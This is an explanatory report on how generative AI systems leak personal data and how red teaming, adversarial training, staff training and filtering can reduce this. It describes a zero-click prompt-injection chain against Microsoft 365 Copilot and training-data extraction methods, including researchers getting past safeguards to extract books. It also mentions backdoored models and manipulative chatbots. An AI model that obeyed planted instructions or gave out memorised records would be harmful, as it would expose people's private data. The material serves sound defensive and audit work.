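# Protecting personal data from generative AI: red teaming, adversarial training, staff training and filtering

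## How generative AI exposes personal data, and the four defences proposed

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, but companies now also build it into email, office software and internal help desks. Nearly all of these products take in personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes facts that identify someone only in combination, such as a postcode, a job title and a year of birth, which may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one.

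Personal data can leave a generative AI system by several routes, and four defences recur in proposals to prevent this. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses, while blue teams detect attacks and repair the weaknesses. Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks, or to an opposing model, so that it learns to resist them. Security training teaches staff and users what to keep out of an AI tool and what to be suspicious of. Filters inspect a model's inputs and outputs and remove or block personal data.

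### Models, prompts, document stores and agents

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions improve. Much of that writing comes from the web and includes names and addresses. After this pre-training, the developer or a customer may train the model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text, a step called fine-tuning.

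The prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it. In most products it contains much that the user never sees: standing instructions from the company that built the application, earlier turns of the conversation, and passages from documents. The application usually gets these passages by searching a document store for those most relevant to the user's question. It copies them into the prompt, and the model composes an answer from them, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a company keep its records up to date without retraining the model, but the model can repeat whatever the search returns. Many chatbots also have a memory, a set of notes about a user that the application carries from one conversation to the next.

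An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading email or querying a database. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and the application carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. This cycle repeats until the task is done, often with nobody watching. The user's request, the retrieved documents and the tool results all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from content that looks like one.

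### Exchange and aggregation

Exchange is the passing of personal data between people, models, tools and organisations. An employee who pastes a medical certificate into a chatbot passes it to the company that runs the chatbot, and an agent that copies the certificate into an email passes it on again. Exchange can be legitimate, since a payroll office has to know salaries, but it becomes a problem when data reaches a recipient who should not have it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that drafts an email to an employee's manager and mentions that the employee is talking to other companies about a job. Nobody attacked the assistant, and it may have been allowed to know about the job search.

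Aggregation means pooling personal data in training sets, document stores or memory, or combining scattered facts into a profile. Pooling makes any single failure more harmful, and combining can produce a sensitive fact that no record contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) is a benchmark for this second problem, in which the sensitive conclusion is absent from every individual tool result and appears only when the agent puts several together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines the same problem in groups of agents, where each agent's answer is harmless by itself. In a workplace, a calendar might show that someone is away every second Thursday, an expenses file might show parking near a hospital, and a chat log might contain a question about long-term sick pay. Together these could suggest a medical condition, although none of them states a diagnosis.

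*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds that the two least-covered risks are leakage by combination and inference over the course of a session. Information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data may travel, is the only kind of safeguard in the survey that addresses both.

### Five ways of losing personal data

Generative AI can expose personal data in five ways: disclosure to a provider, memorised training data, leakage from documents or memory, inference and linking, and theft through prompt injection. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) uses similar categories, but it groups document leaks with prompt injection and separates inferring a fact from looking one up.

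Disclosure to a provider, the company that runs the AI service, requires no flaw in the model. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of an agency in New South Wales, Australia, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports that the upload affected 2,031 people and included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The agency found no evidence that any third party had obtained the data.

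The provider's terms and security determine what happens after such an upload. Mireshghallah and Li record that Anthropic changed its consumer terms in September 2025 to keep conversations for five years instead of 30 days unless the user opts out, and that a US court order of May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve chats its users had deleted. Business contracts commonly have stricter terms. A more recent test suggests that prompts sometimes reach third parties. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique web addresses and marked login credentials. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

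Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training text that it can later reproduce. An extraction attack queries a model to recover that text. Du and colleagues recount an early demonstration in which researchers sent GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, many different opening phrases and got back large amounts of its training data. Other teams have shown models giving out full names, addresses and phone numbers. A membership inference attack establishes only whether a given record was in a training set or document store, but that is revealing enough if the store holds disciplinary cases. Researchers disagree about how much memorisation matters for people's privacy today. Mireshghallah and Li think the threat from word-for-word reproduction of pre-training text is overstated, but they regard fine-tuning as a real threat because it trains a model repeatedly on small collections of text.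 This matters to employers because their own files would enter a model through fine-tuning.

An application can leak personal data that was never in the model's weights by retrieving it from documents or memory and showing it to the wrong person. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, shows users only what they already have permission to view, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that employees can often view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and group memberships that no one has reviewed in years. Before AI assistants, most of that material stayed out of sight because searching for it was tedious. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that polices AI agents and so has an interest in the problem, told Fortune that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to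 employees who should not have had access. Memory can also leak in more mundane ways, such as when a chatbot in voice mode reads out a private detail on a crowded train.

Attribute inference means deducing a personal fact, such as location or health, from text that does not state it. Linking connects records about the same person. If one of the records was anonymous or pseudonymous, the result is deanonymisation, which researchers have achieved with real online accounts. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats memorisation and inference as fundamentally distinct, so deleting someone's data from a training set does not stop a model from inferring facts about them from new text. Mireshghallah and Li reproduce a query in which ChatGPT's deep research, an agent that searches the web at length, found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's source code. This could happen to someone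 who has never used an AI product, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. In December 2026 researchers at Cato AI Labs described three such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called ReLeak. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) sets out the sequence. An attacker sends an email, which sits unopened in the inbox. When the user later asks Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, and the email's text steers it into sending work data to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls ReLeak a campaign, but Cato knows of no use against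 real victims, and Microsoft closed the three paths between 17 September and 15 November 2026. This kind of theft is possible when an agent can read private data, takes in content from strangers and can send something out.

Researchers have studied the five losses very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 48 per cent dealt with leakage of training data and 44 per cent with protecting conversations from the provider or from interception, mostly through cryptography and decentralised training. Leakage through agents accounted for 2 per cent. Agents hardly existed for most of that period, so the count was bound to include little work on them, and it reflects the existing body of research better than current priorities.

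### The HR chatbot

All five losses can occur in a chatbot for a human resources (HR) department. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a case study. Employees ask this internal assistant about company policy and their own employment data, such as their remaining vacation days. It checks who the user is, accepts text or speech, and searches a document store and the internet. If the company has also given it a memory and access to the department's mailbox, and rents the underlying model from an outside provider, a question about unused leave takes the following path.

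1. The employee signs in and asks the question. People who are unsure what a chatbot needs tend to tell it too much, such as the illness that kept them from taking the leave.
2. The application searches the document store, which holds policies, contracts and leave records, and consults its memory of earlier conversations. Where permissions are too broad it may fetch a colleague's record as well. This is the point of leakage from documents or memory.
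3. The application joins the question, the passages and its standing instructions into one prompt and sends it to the provider. Whatever personal data the prompt contains, the provider now has. This is disclosure to a provider.
4. The model composes a reply. If someone fine-tuned it on personnel files, it may reproduce memorised training data. It may also connect absences, benefits and past questions and arrive at a conclusion about the employee's health, which is inference and linking.
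5. If the model needs more information, it calls a tool that searches the mailbox or the web. A job applicant's email or a web page may carry planted instructions, and the tools that fetch information can also carry it away. This is where theft through prompt injection occurs.
6. The application displays the reply and writes the conversation to a log, which becomes a further pool of personal data. Liao and colleagues point out that a log with voice recordings, transcripts and session identifiers leaves employees unable to deny that they asked a sensitive question.

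People other than the user are exposed too, because the store and the mailbox also hold data on colleagues, applicants and family members named in benefit claims. None of these people can see the conversation.

### LINDDUN and its extension to generative AI

A drawing of this kind is the starting point of LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy problems in the design of a system. Researchers around KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published it in 2011 and have revised it several times. Analysts draw the people, programs, data stores and connections in a diagram, then work through it and ask of each part whether any of seven types of threat can arise there. The initials of the seven make up the name:

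- Linking: associating data items or actions to learn more about a person, as when the provider connects an employee's questions over several months.
- Identifying: learning who someone is, for instance from the job title and office in an unsigned complaint.
- Non-repudiation: being able to pin a statement on someone, as with the voice log.
- Detecting: deducing that someone is involved in something, such as finding out that a colleague has a disciplinary file without reading it.
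- Data disclosure: collecting, storing, processing or sharing more personal data than necessary.
- Unawareness and unintervenability: leaving people uninformed about what happens to their data, or without any say in it.
- Non-compliance: departing from law, standards or good practice.

Each type has a tree of increasingly specific causes, called threat characteristics. An analyst follows the branches to reach a finding that an engineer can act on, such as a log that keeps unnecessary recordings.

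The original method did not cover models that memorise, improvise or act on their own. To extend it, Liao and colleagues reviewed the research literature on privacy attacks, and three of them analysed the HR chatbot with the existing method and found 127 threats. Two industry practitioners then checked the list. The extended method adds nine threat characteristics and 100 worked examples. The new characteristics include fabrication, where a model invents personal data and presents it as accurate, and interference with personal decisions, which covers chatbots that flatter or manipulate. The team then tried the extended method on a more complicated system, an assistant made up of several agents on a phone or laptop. They found 98 threats, of which only nine depended on a new characteristic, and concluded that most privacy problems of generative AI fit existing categories. The counts reflect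 expert judgement about what could go wrong and do not measure how often it does.

The team also identified six common attacker models in the literature, which are recurring patterns of who obtains which data from whom. Despite the name, several can occur without malicious intent if a system is badly designed or collects too much data.

| Common attacker model | What leaks, and to whom | In the HR chatbot | Share of surveyed papers |
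|---|---|---|---|
| User-to-system | The system or its operator collects, infers or coaxes out more than it needs from a user's input | Follow-up questions draw out a diagnosis | 13% |
| System-to-user | A user obtains training data, other people's conversations or hidden instructions from the replies | An employee learns a colleague's salary | 45% |
| Pre-training to fine-tuning | A party that fine-tunes a model recovers records from its original training set | A contractor adapting the model recovers details of strangers | 13% |
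| System-to-agent | A model with a planted back door gives its maker the fine-tuning records or the application's files | A compromised model exposes personnel files | 4% |
| Agent-to-system | An agent passes files, logs or conversations to outside tools, other agents or attackers, by mistake or under manipulation | An applicant's email makes the chatbot send out contracts | 13% |
| Residual leakage | A party with access to intermediate computations reconstructs the text behind them | Another customer on a shared server recovers an employee's question | 24% |

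The shares overlap because one paper can cover several models. Residual leakage comes from the long lists of numbers that a model turns text into as it works. These lists can look meaningless but still contain enough information to rebuild the original text. An attacker who obtains them does not need to get the chatbot to reveal anything, so checks on prompts and replies do not prevent the leak.

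### From threats to mitigations

A list of threats is useful only if it helps engineers choose countermeasures. In September 2026, several of the same researchers argued in *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) that at present it does not. They accept that many threats and mitigations are known for generative AI, but say that hardly anything connects the two at a useful level of detail. Existing guidance covers data disclosure in general, so engineers choose a countermeasure without considering the specific cause that the threat analysis found.

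Their example is again an HR chatbot, which makes a false statement about an employee that isn't based on any record. A LINDDUN analysis would class this as data disclosure, for which the standard advice is to collect less data, separate what remains and hide it. These measures were designed for databases and don't help here, because the data did not exist until the model produced it. The employee's right to correct or erase personal data is also hard to apply, because there is no entry to correct and suppressing one reply does not prevent a similar one later.

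The party facing a threat may be unable to apply a mitigation that would work in principle. A company that uses a model through a provider's online interface cannot change how the model was trained, so it cannot, for example, apply differential privacy during training, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change a system's outputs. Bellemans and colleagues therefore want every mitigation to carry a label stating whether it requires control of the training data, the weights or only the prompts, how much it reduces usefulness, and what it assumes. They want infeasible options removed before the rest are ranked, and they want guidance to be explicit when no adequate mitigation exists.

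This position paper leaves the matching of threats to mitigations as future work. It cites a partial precedent, a survey by Wang and colleagues that pairs risks with countermeasures for each stage of a model's life and notes what access the defender would need. However, that survey uses broad classes of risk, so the complaint about detail still applies.

### What each defence is meant to stop

Four parties can protect personal data, and each controls different things. The model developer controls the training data and the weights. The application builder writes the software around the model, and so controls the standing instructions, the document store and the tools. The employer decides which products staff may use and which files those products can reach. The user decides what to type and what to approve. One organisation may have several of these roles. A company that downloads a model,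 fine-tunes it and builds its own HR chatbot is both builder and employer, and takes on part of the developer's role.

The four defences come from different sources. *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues, 2024) lists mitigations drawn from twelve earlier surveys. The list includes cleaning of training data, adversarial training, and guardrails at the interface that detect suspicious queries or limit their number, but not red teaming or staff training. Employers tend to start with staff training and upload controls. After its breach, for example, the NSW Reconstruction Authority expanded mandatory staff training and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools.

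The table below gives the purpose of each defence and who can apply it. Filtering here includes redaction, which means removing, masking or replacing personal data in text. This can happen before training, before a prompt leaves the organisation or before a reply reaches the user.

| Kind of loss | Red and blue teaming | Adversarial training | Training of staff and users | Input and output filtering |
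|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a provider | Find the routes by which personal data reaches outside services; detect uploads. Who: employer, application builder | No direct role, since the loss happens before the model replies | Stop people from pasting or uploading records into unapproved tools. Who: employer, user | Redact prompts before they leave; block uploads. Who: employer, application builder, user |
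| Memorised training data | Attempt extraction and membership inference before release; repair what turns up. Who: model developer, or a builder that fine-tunes | Teach the model to withhold training records. Who: model developer, or a builder that fine-tunes | Teach those who assemble training sets to leave personal data out. Who: model developer, employer | Redact training data; block replies that contain personal data. Who: model developer, application builder |
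| Leakage from documents or memory | Query the system as different users to find records they should not reach; correct permissions. Who: application builder, employer | Teach the model to judge which recipient may have which data. Who: model developer | Teach file owners to restrict access, and users to clear stored memories. Who: employer, user | Screen retrieved passages and replies against the user's permissions. Who: application builder, employer |
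| Inference and linking | Try to deduce facts or identities from text and from combined answers. Who: model developer, application builder, employer | Train a rewriting model against an opponent that guesses facts about the writer; teach models to refuse profiling. Who: model developer, application builder | Make people aware of what small details reveal together. Who: employer, user | Remove or blur identifying details; block requests for profiles. Who: application builder, employer, user |
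| Theft through prompt injection | Plant test instructions in emails, files and web pages; watch for data leaving. Who: model developer, application builder, employer | Teach the model to ignore instructions inside content. Who: model developer | Teach users to limit an agent's access and to check actions before approving them. Who: employer, user | Screen incoming content for instructions; restrict outgoing requests. Who: application builder, employer |

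## Testing whether a model gives up personal data from its training set

A developer can find out whether a model exposes memorised personal data by attacking it before release. An extraction audit measures how much training text the model reproduces, and a membership audit measures how reliably someone can identify which records were in the training set. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) points out that the two audits sometimes give different results for the same model, because a model can assign a training record an unusually high probability without ever reproducing it.

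### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues published the best-known early extraction attack, on GPT-2. Researchers then had no efficient way to check whether an output came from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how they used the public internet as a stand-in for the training set and searched Google by hand for suspicious outputs. Later studies used models with public training data. They gave a model the opening of a known training passage and checked whether it wrote the rest. This method gives a rough estimate of the most an attacker could recover, while attacks without access to the training text give a rough estimate of the least.

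Giving a chatbot the start of a passage rarely gets it to reproduce training data, because developers train chatbots to answer users, not to continue their text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues nevertheless got ChatGPT to do so with a simple, repetitive prompt, in work that later appeared as *Scalable extraction of training data from aligned, production language models*. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), Nasr's team verified the results by counting only outputs that exactly matched at least 50 tokens of text from a large collection resembling the likely training data. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and 50 of them make about 38 words. The longest exact match was just over 4,000 characters.

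### The audit step by step

The auditor first chooses records whose exposure would do harm, especially those that occur many times in the training set, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. Finding them in a large collection takes automatic detectors, which make many mistakes. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran detectors on the Pile, a public training collection of 383 billion tokens. The detectors flagged about 1.3 million North American phone numbers without a country code, but a hand check of a sample suggested that only about 278,000 were real. One false alarm was the largest whole number that a common computer format can hold, which begins with the area code for Dallas.

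If the auditor controls the training, the next step is to plant unique test strings, often called canaries. For example, the builder of an HR chatbot might add an invented employee with a random telephone number to the personnel files before fine-tuning. A model can't work out a random number from general patterns, so if it reproduces the number, it must have memorised it. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) recommends the same kind of audit for models that generate artificial health records, which might reproduce the rest of a real patient's history when given the start.

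Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran such an experiment with realistic values instead of random ones in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between one and 50 times, and kept 1,000 similar values out of training for comparison.

The auditor then queries the model, and the result depends heavily on what the prompt contains. Noor and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the text just before the missing value, which favours the attacker. The number of attempts also matters, because most products choose each word partly at random. If a single attempt produces a record with probability *p*, *n* attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a record comes out once in 1,000 attempts on average, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts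 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and an audit that tries each record once would probably miss it.

After that, the auditor has to check every hit against the training data, because models learn the format of email addresses as well as particular addresses, and often invent new ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* reports a test of GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older open model, with 5,000 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences that invite an address or phone number. The model wrote 1,632 distinct strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 matched the training emails used as a reference. For phone numbers, the figures were 939 and 15. An earlier study with the same model and number of prompts had reported 245 email addresses without checking them against the training data.

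A model can produce a match by chance, so the last step is to run the same test on comparable records that it never saw. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training set and 5,000 from entries written after training ended. When prompted for the next ten tokens, the model gave them exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84 per cent. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. Email addresses and phone numbers are usually much shorter than 50 tokens, so this comparison matters more in an audit of personal data than in an audit of long documents.

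Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The auditor scores a suspected training record by the probability the model assigns it, does the same for *N* unseen records, and counts the number *k* that score at least as high. For the suspected record to pass as training data, (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1) must not exceed the false-positive rate the auditor chose in advance. With 999 unseen records and a limit of one per cent, at most nine may match or exceed the suspected record's score. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the unseen records are absent from the training data and resemble the suspected ones in source, format and length.

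### Real addresses from a blank email

*On the Privacy of LLMs* also reports a large audit of whether models leak real personal data. It uses public emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. These emails are part of the Pile. The researchers listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original emails and the Pile, and counted an output as a leak only if it was on the list. They tested seven models trained on the Pile, the largest of which was GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model with six billion weights. Auditors still use models of this age because the training data of most newer ones is secret.

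One type of prompt was an email header with fields such as sender, recipient and subject left blank. GPT-J-6B received it 5,000 times in each of three runs. On average, it wrote 4,963 different email-like strings per run, and 374 of them were addresses from the list, so about one in 13 was a verified leak. The table compares this prompt with two others, the unfinished sentences and the first twelve words of real training emails.

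| Model | Weights | Blank header | Unfinished sentence | Start of a real training email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 |

*Distinct real email addresses recovered per 5,000 prompts, averaged over three runs.*

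The four Pythia models share the same design and training data and differ only in size, so comparing them shows the effect of size. The model with 1.4 billion weights is about nine times as large as the one with 160 million, and it leaked about forty times as much from the blank header. Knowing real training text helped surprisingly little with extracting email addresses, probably because a blank header already looks like the start of the training emails. It helped more with phone numbers, raising the number GPT-J-6B leaked per run from 76 to 180.

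Repetition had a large effect as well. Across all 63 runs, the researchers recovered three of the 1,806 addresses that occur once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times, or 27 per cent. The rate stayed below one per cent for addresses with up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. An address occurs that often when, for example, it is in a signature that every reply quotes. The person most exposed may therefore be someone who writes a lot of email.

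When personal data is used for fine-tuning, far fewer repetitions can be enough to expose it. Noor and colleagues extracted 88 per cent of the values they had planted ten times from Gemma-2-2B and 64 per cent from LLaMA-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B until the count reached 20. To rule out that some values were just easier to learn, they also planted the same 50 values in Gemma-2-2B's fine-tuning data at increasing frequencies. The share extracted rose from zero at one occurrence to 36 per cent at five, 90 per cent at ten and 98 per cent at 50. These rates are not directly comparable with the Enron results, because the attacker had the surrounding text and each model went through the fine-tuning data three times. They do support Mireshghallah and Li's view that fine-tuning on small collections is the more serious threat. An employee's phone number could easily occur ten times in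 an HR department's files.

### Memorised or guessed

Subramani and colleagues measured leakage by giving Pythia models the text that precedes each of 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses in the Pile. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, completed 13.6 per cent of them exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7 per cent. Email addresses leaked most often, with the largest model completing nearly 20 per cent of them.

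Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most hits of this kind are guesses. If the preceding text mentions Jane Doe and her employer, a model can construct a plausible email address without having memorised it. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The largest model reproduced about one per cent of email addresses. On average, 90 per cent of the answer was already in the prompt when it succeeded, compared with 50 per cent when it failed. Many of the phone numbers it got right differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt. When the researchers looked only at prompts that contained little of the answer, there were almost no hits in any language.

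This casts doubt on the 13.6 per cent figure, since Subramani and colleagues did not separate prompts that contained strong clues from those that did not. The Enron result is harder to explain this way, because a blank header contains no names, and guessing alone would be unlikely to make addresses with 50 or more occurrences 160 times as likely to appear in the output as those with one. Some of the verified addresses may still be guesses, because Enron used a predictable pattern of first name and surname, but even a correct guess exposes a real contact detail.

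### Leakage across languages

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether models also reveal personal data from English web pages when prompted in another language. They took passages that precede 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. A search for 200 translations of each type found no exact copies online, so the models had probably never seen the translated passages.

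English prompts extracted the most personal data, but translated prompts often worked too. Llama 3.2 3B, a multilingual model, leaked 329 email addresses in English and 195 in French. GPT-J-6B, which was trained mainly on English, leaked 726 in English and 121 in French. Translating the prompts reduced extraction most for phone numbers. Paraphrasing the English passages cut the number of leaked handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third, and paraphrasing in another language cut it to about a tenth. An attacker therefore needs something close to the original context, though not necessarily in the original language.

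The Llama and Qwen results are somewhat uncertain because the models' developers have not confirmed that these passages were in the training data. The experiment also has no comparison with unseen records, and the objection from Luo and colleagues applies, since a name stays the same in translation and can still reveal an address. Even so, a developer who tests a safeguard only in English cannot assume that it works in other languages.

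### Books and encyclopaedia text

Some striking extraction results concern published text, which is easier to verify than personal data and raises questions of copyright. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. They supplied a short opening passage, repeatedly asked the model to continue it, and counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on Gemini or Grok. The Gemini run cost $2.44. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training had ended, and extracted no text from it.

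Most of the experiments recovered ten per cent of a book or less, and all four models have since had successors. The percentages are also a poor guide to personal data, because a famous novel is copied and quoted far more often than most people's records. But with personal data too, a refusal is weak evidence that a model has not memorised something. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter but produced more text when new attempts began at later chapters.

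Standard tests can also underestimate leakage because they require a perfect copy. They usually take the model's single most probable continuation and reject it if one comma differs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate the total probability of all continuations within five small edits of the original. Random sampling could take about 100,000 attempts per passage to do this reliably. Their method builds the continuation one token at a time, keeping the 20 most probable partial versions at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final versions that are close enough to the original. The sum is a guaranteed minimum for the total probability, and calculating it takes roughly as much computation as 20 attempts.

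Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the standard test counted 0.61 per cent as extractable and the new method counted 2.57 per cent. The rate for passages written after training stayed near zero. Whether a near-exact copy exposes personal data depends on the record. A medical note with a misplaced comma exposes the patient as much as an exact copy would, while a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else or to nobody.

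### Testing for membership

A membership test usually relies on a model's tendency to predict its training text better than other text. The auditor scores each record by how well the model predicts it and counts records above a set threshold as members of the training set. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

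Many published results are unreliable because the records in the training set (members) differ in other ways from those outside it (non-members). If all the non-members are more recent, for instance, a test can succeed by recognising newer topics. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to "blind" methods that never query the model and still beat published attacks on the same benchmarks. They instead use models whose developers have released copies saved partway through training, and compare text used just before the save with text used just after it. Both come from the same source, but the saved model has seen only the earlier text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) match members and non-members on three characteristics and search the training data to confirm that the non-members are absent. They also cover later stages of training, which earlier benchmarks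 tended to neglect.

The results of membership tests on personal data vary with the kind of training. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses from 25 languages, and all performed close to chance on pre-training data. Fine-tuned models are sometimes much easier to test. Noor and colleagues obtained AUCs above 0.96 for several fine-tuned models, but between 0.51 and 0.74 in other training settings. The same membership score barely predicted which planted values the models would reveal (AUC 0.54), so an auditor who wants to know whose phone number a model will reveal has to attempt extraction.

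Auditors can also run membership tests on document stores. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes a test that splits a document in two, asks the system a question based on one part, and compares the answer with the original document. If the document is in the store, the system will probably retrieve it and answer in similar words. The AUC ranged from 0.58 for a set of trivia questions to 0.90 for questions about Wikipedia passages, so success on one collection is a poor predictor of success on another. Repeated experiments with the same basic set-up produced AUCs from 0.62 to 0.69, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. All four collections were public question-and-answer sets. A company's private files might be easier to detect because the model could not answer from general knowledge.

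### What a clean audit shows

An extraction audit that finds no leaks shows that particular prompts, in a limited number of attempts, did not extract any of the records the auditor could check. This result is useful when the test was demanding. For example, if an attacker who knows the surrounding text cannot extract canaries repeated 50 times in the training data, the same attack is unlikely to extract a similar record that occurs once. An audit can also show whether a new version of a model leaks more than the previous one.

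A model may still give up personal data even if a test extracts none, especially if the sample is small. When Noor and colleagues used differential privacy in training, no model revealed any of the 80 values they had planted 50 times. For a random sample of 80, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers warn that more attempts or better prompts might succeed. A model can also pass because an output filter blocks memorised text. That text remains in the weights, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter may be able to extract it.

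Later training can also undo a clean result. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* cites experiments in which models that had supposedly forgotten certain text could reproduce it again after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data. Attackers may also be able to increase leakage by contributing to the training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on about 5,000 mathematics and coding questions and then tried to extract the questions. Planting 50 examples in the training data raised the share recoverable almost word for word from 2.38 to 8.84 per cent in one model, and the best filter they tried missed most of the planted examples. They did not test personal data, but a company that retrains its chatbot on users' conversations would need to repeat the audit after each round of training.

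## Red and blue teaming of assistants and agents that handle personal data

An HR chatbot could pass an extraction audit and still show an employee a colleague's salary from its document store. To find such leaks, a red team attacks the whole application, including its permissions, its tools and the content it reads.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military used one to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union. The idea later spread to computer security, and Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. By October 2024 that team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works.

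### How an exercise works

The teams first decide what must not happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it, since this is more likely to uncover risks that matter in practice. For personal data, the harm is usually information flowing where it should not. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) writes each forbidden flow as a rule that names the sender, the person concerned, the information, the recipient and the route. A rule for the HR chatbot might forbid it to email an employee's sick-leave record to a job applicant. A rule such as "protect health data" would be too vague, because the payroll office may need the same record. At this stage the blue team also maps the data stores, permissions and outgoing connections, and lists existing safeguards.

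Next, the testers fill a copy of the system with records of invented people, since a successful attack on real records would be a breach. Each record should contain a canary, as in an extraction audit, so that the blue team can search for it in replies, tool calls and network traffic. The copy should keep the live system's permissions, including any mistakes in them, because an attack may exploit those mistakes.

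A red team can consist of people, programs or both. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds in practice: hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at events, and language models that attack other models. People are better at inventing attacks and judging context, while programs can run thousands of variations and repeat each one to estimate how often it works. Microsoft's team automates much of its testing with PyRIT, a free tool it developed, but still relies on people to set priorities and design attacks on whole systems. Some testers also act as ordinary users, who can cause a failure without meaning to.

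Comparing attackers is fair only if they have equal resources. *SwarmLeak* (2026) compares single attacking agents with coordinated groups and gives both the same token budget. Otherwise a group might do better simply by trying more often. While the red team prepares, the blue team switches on the monitoring it would use in normal operation. If the blue team tuned its alarms to the planned attacks, the exercise would overstate how much they catch.

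The teams also have to agree on what counts as a leak. *SwarmLeak* notes, citing earlier research, that a model's answers to questions about privacy can differ from what it discloses when it carries out a task, so those answers are weak evidence. It is better to count a leak whenever a protected detail reaches a forbidden recipient, whether in a reply, a tool call or a web request, even if the final reply looks harmless. Searching for the canaries will catch exact copies but miss paraphrases, as well as a diagnosis that someone could piece together from several answers, so a person or a second model also has to read the conversations.

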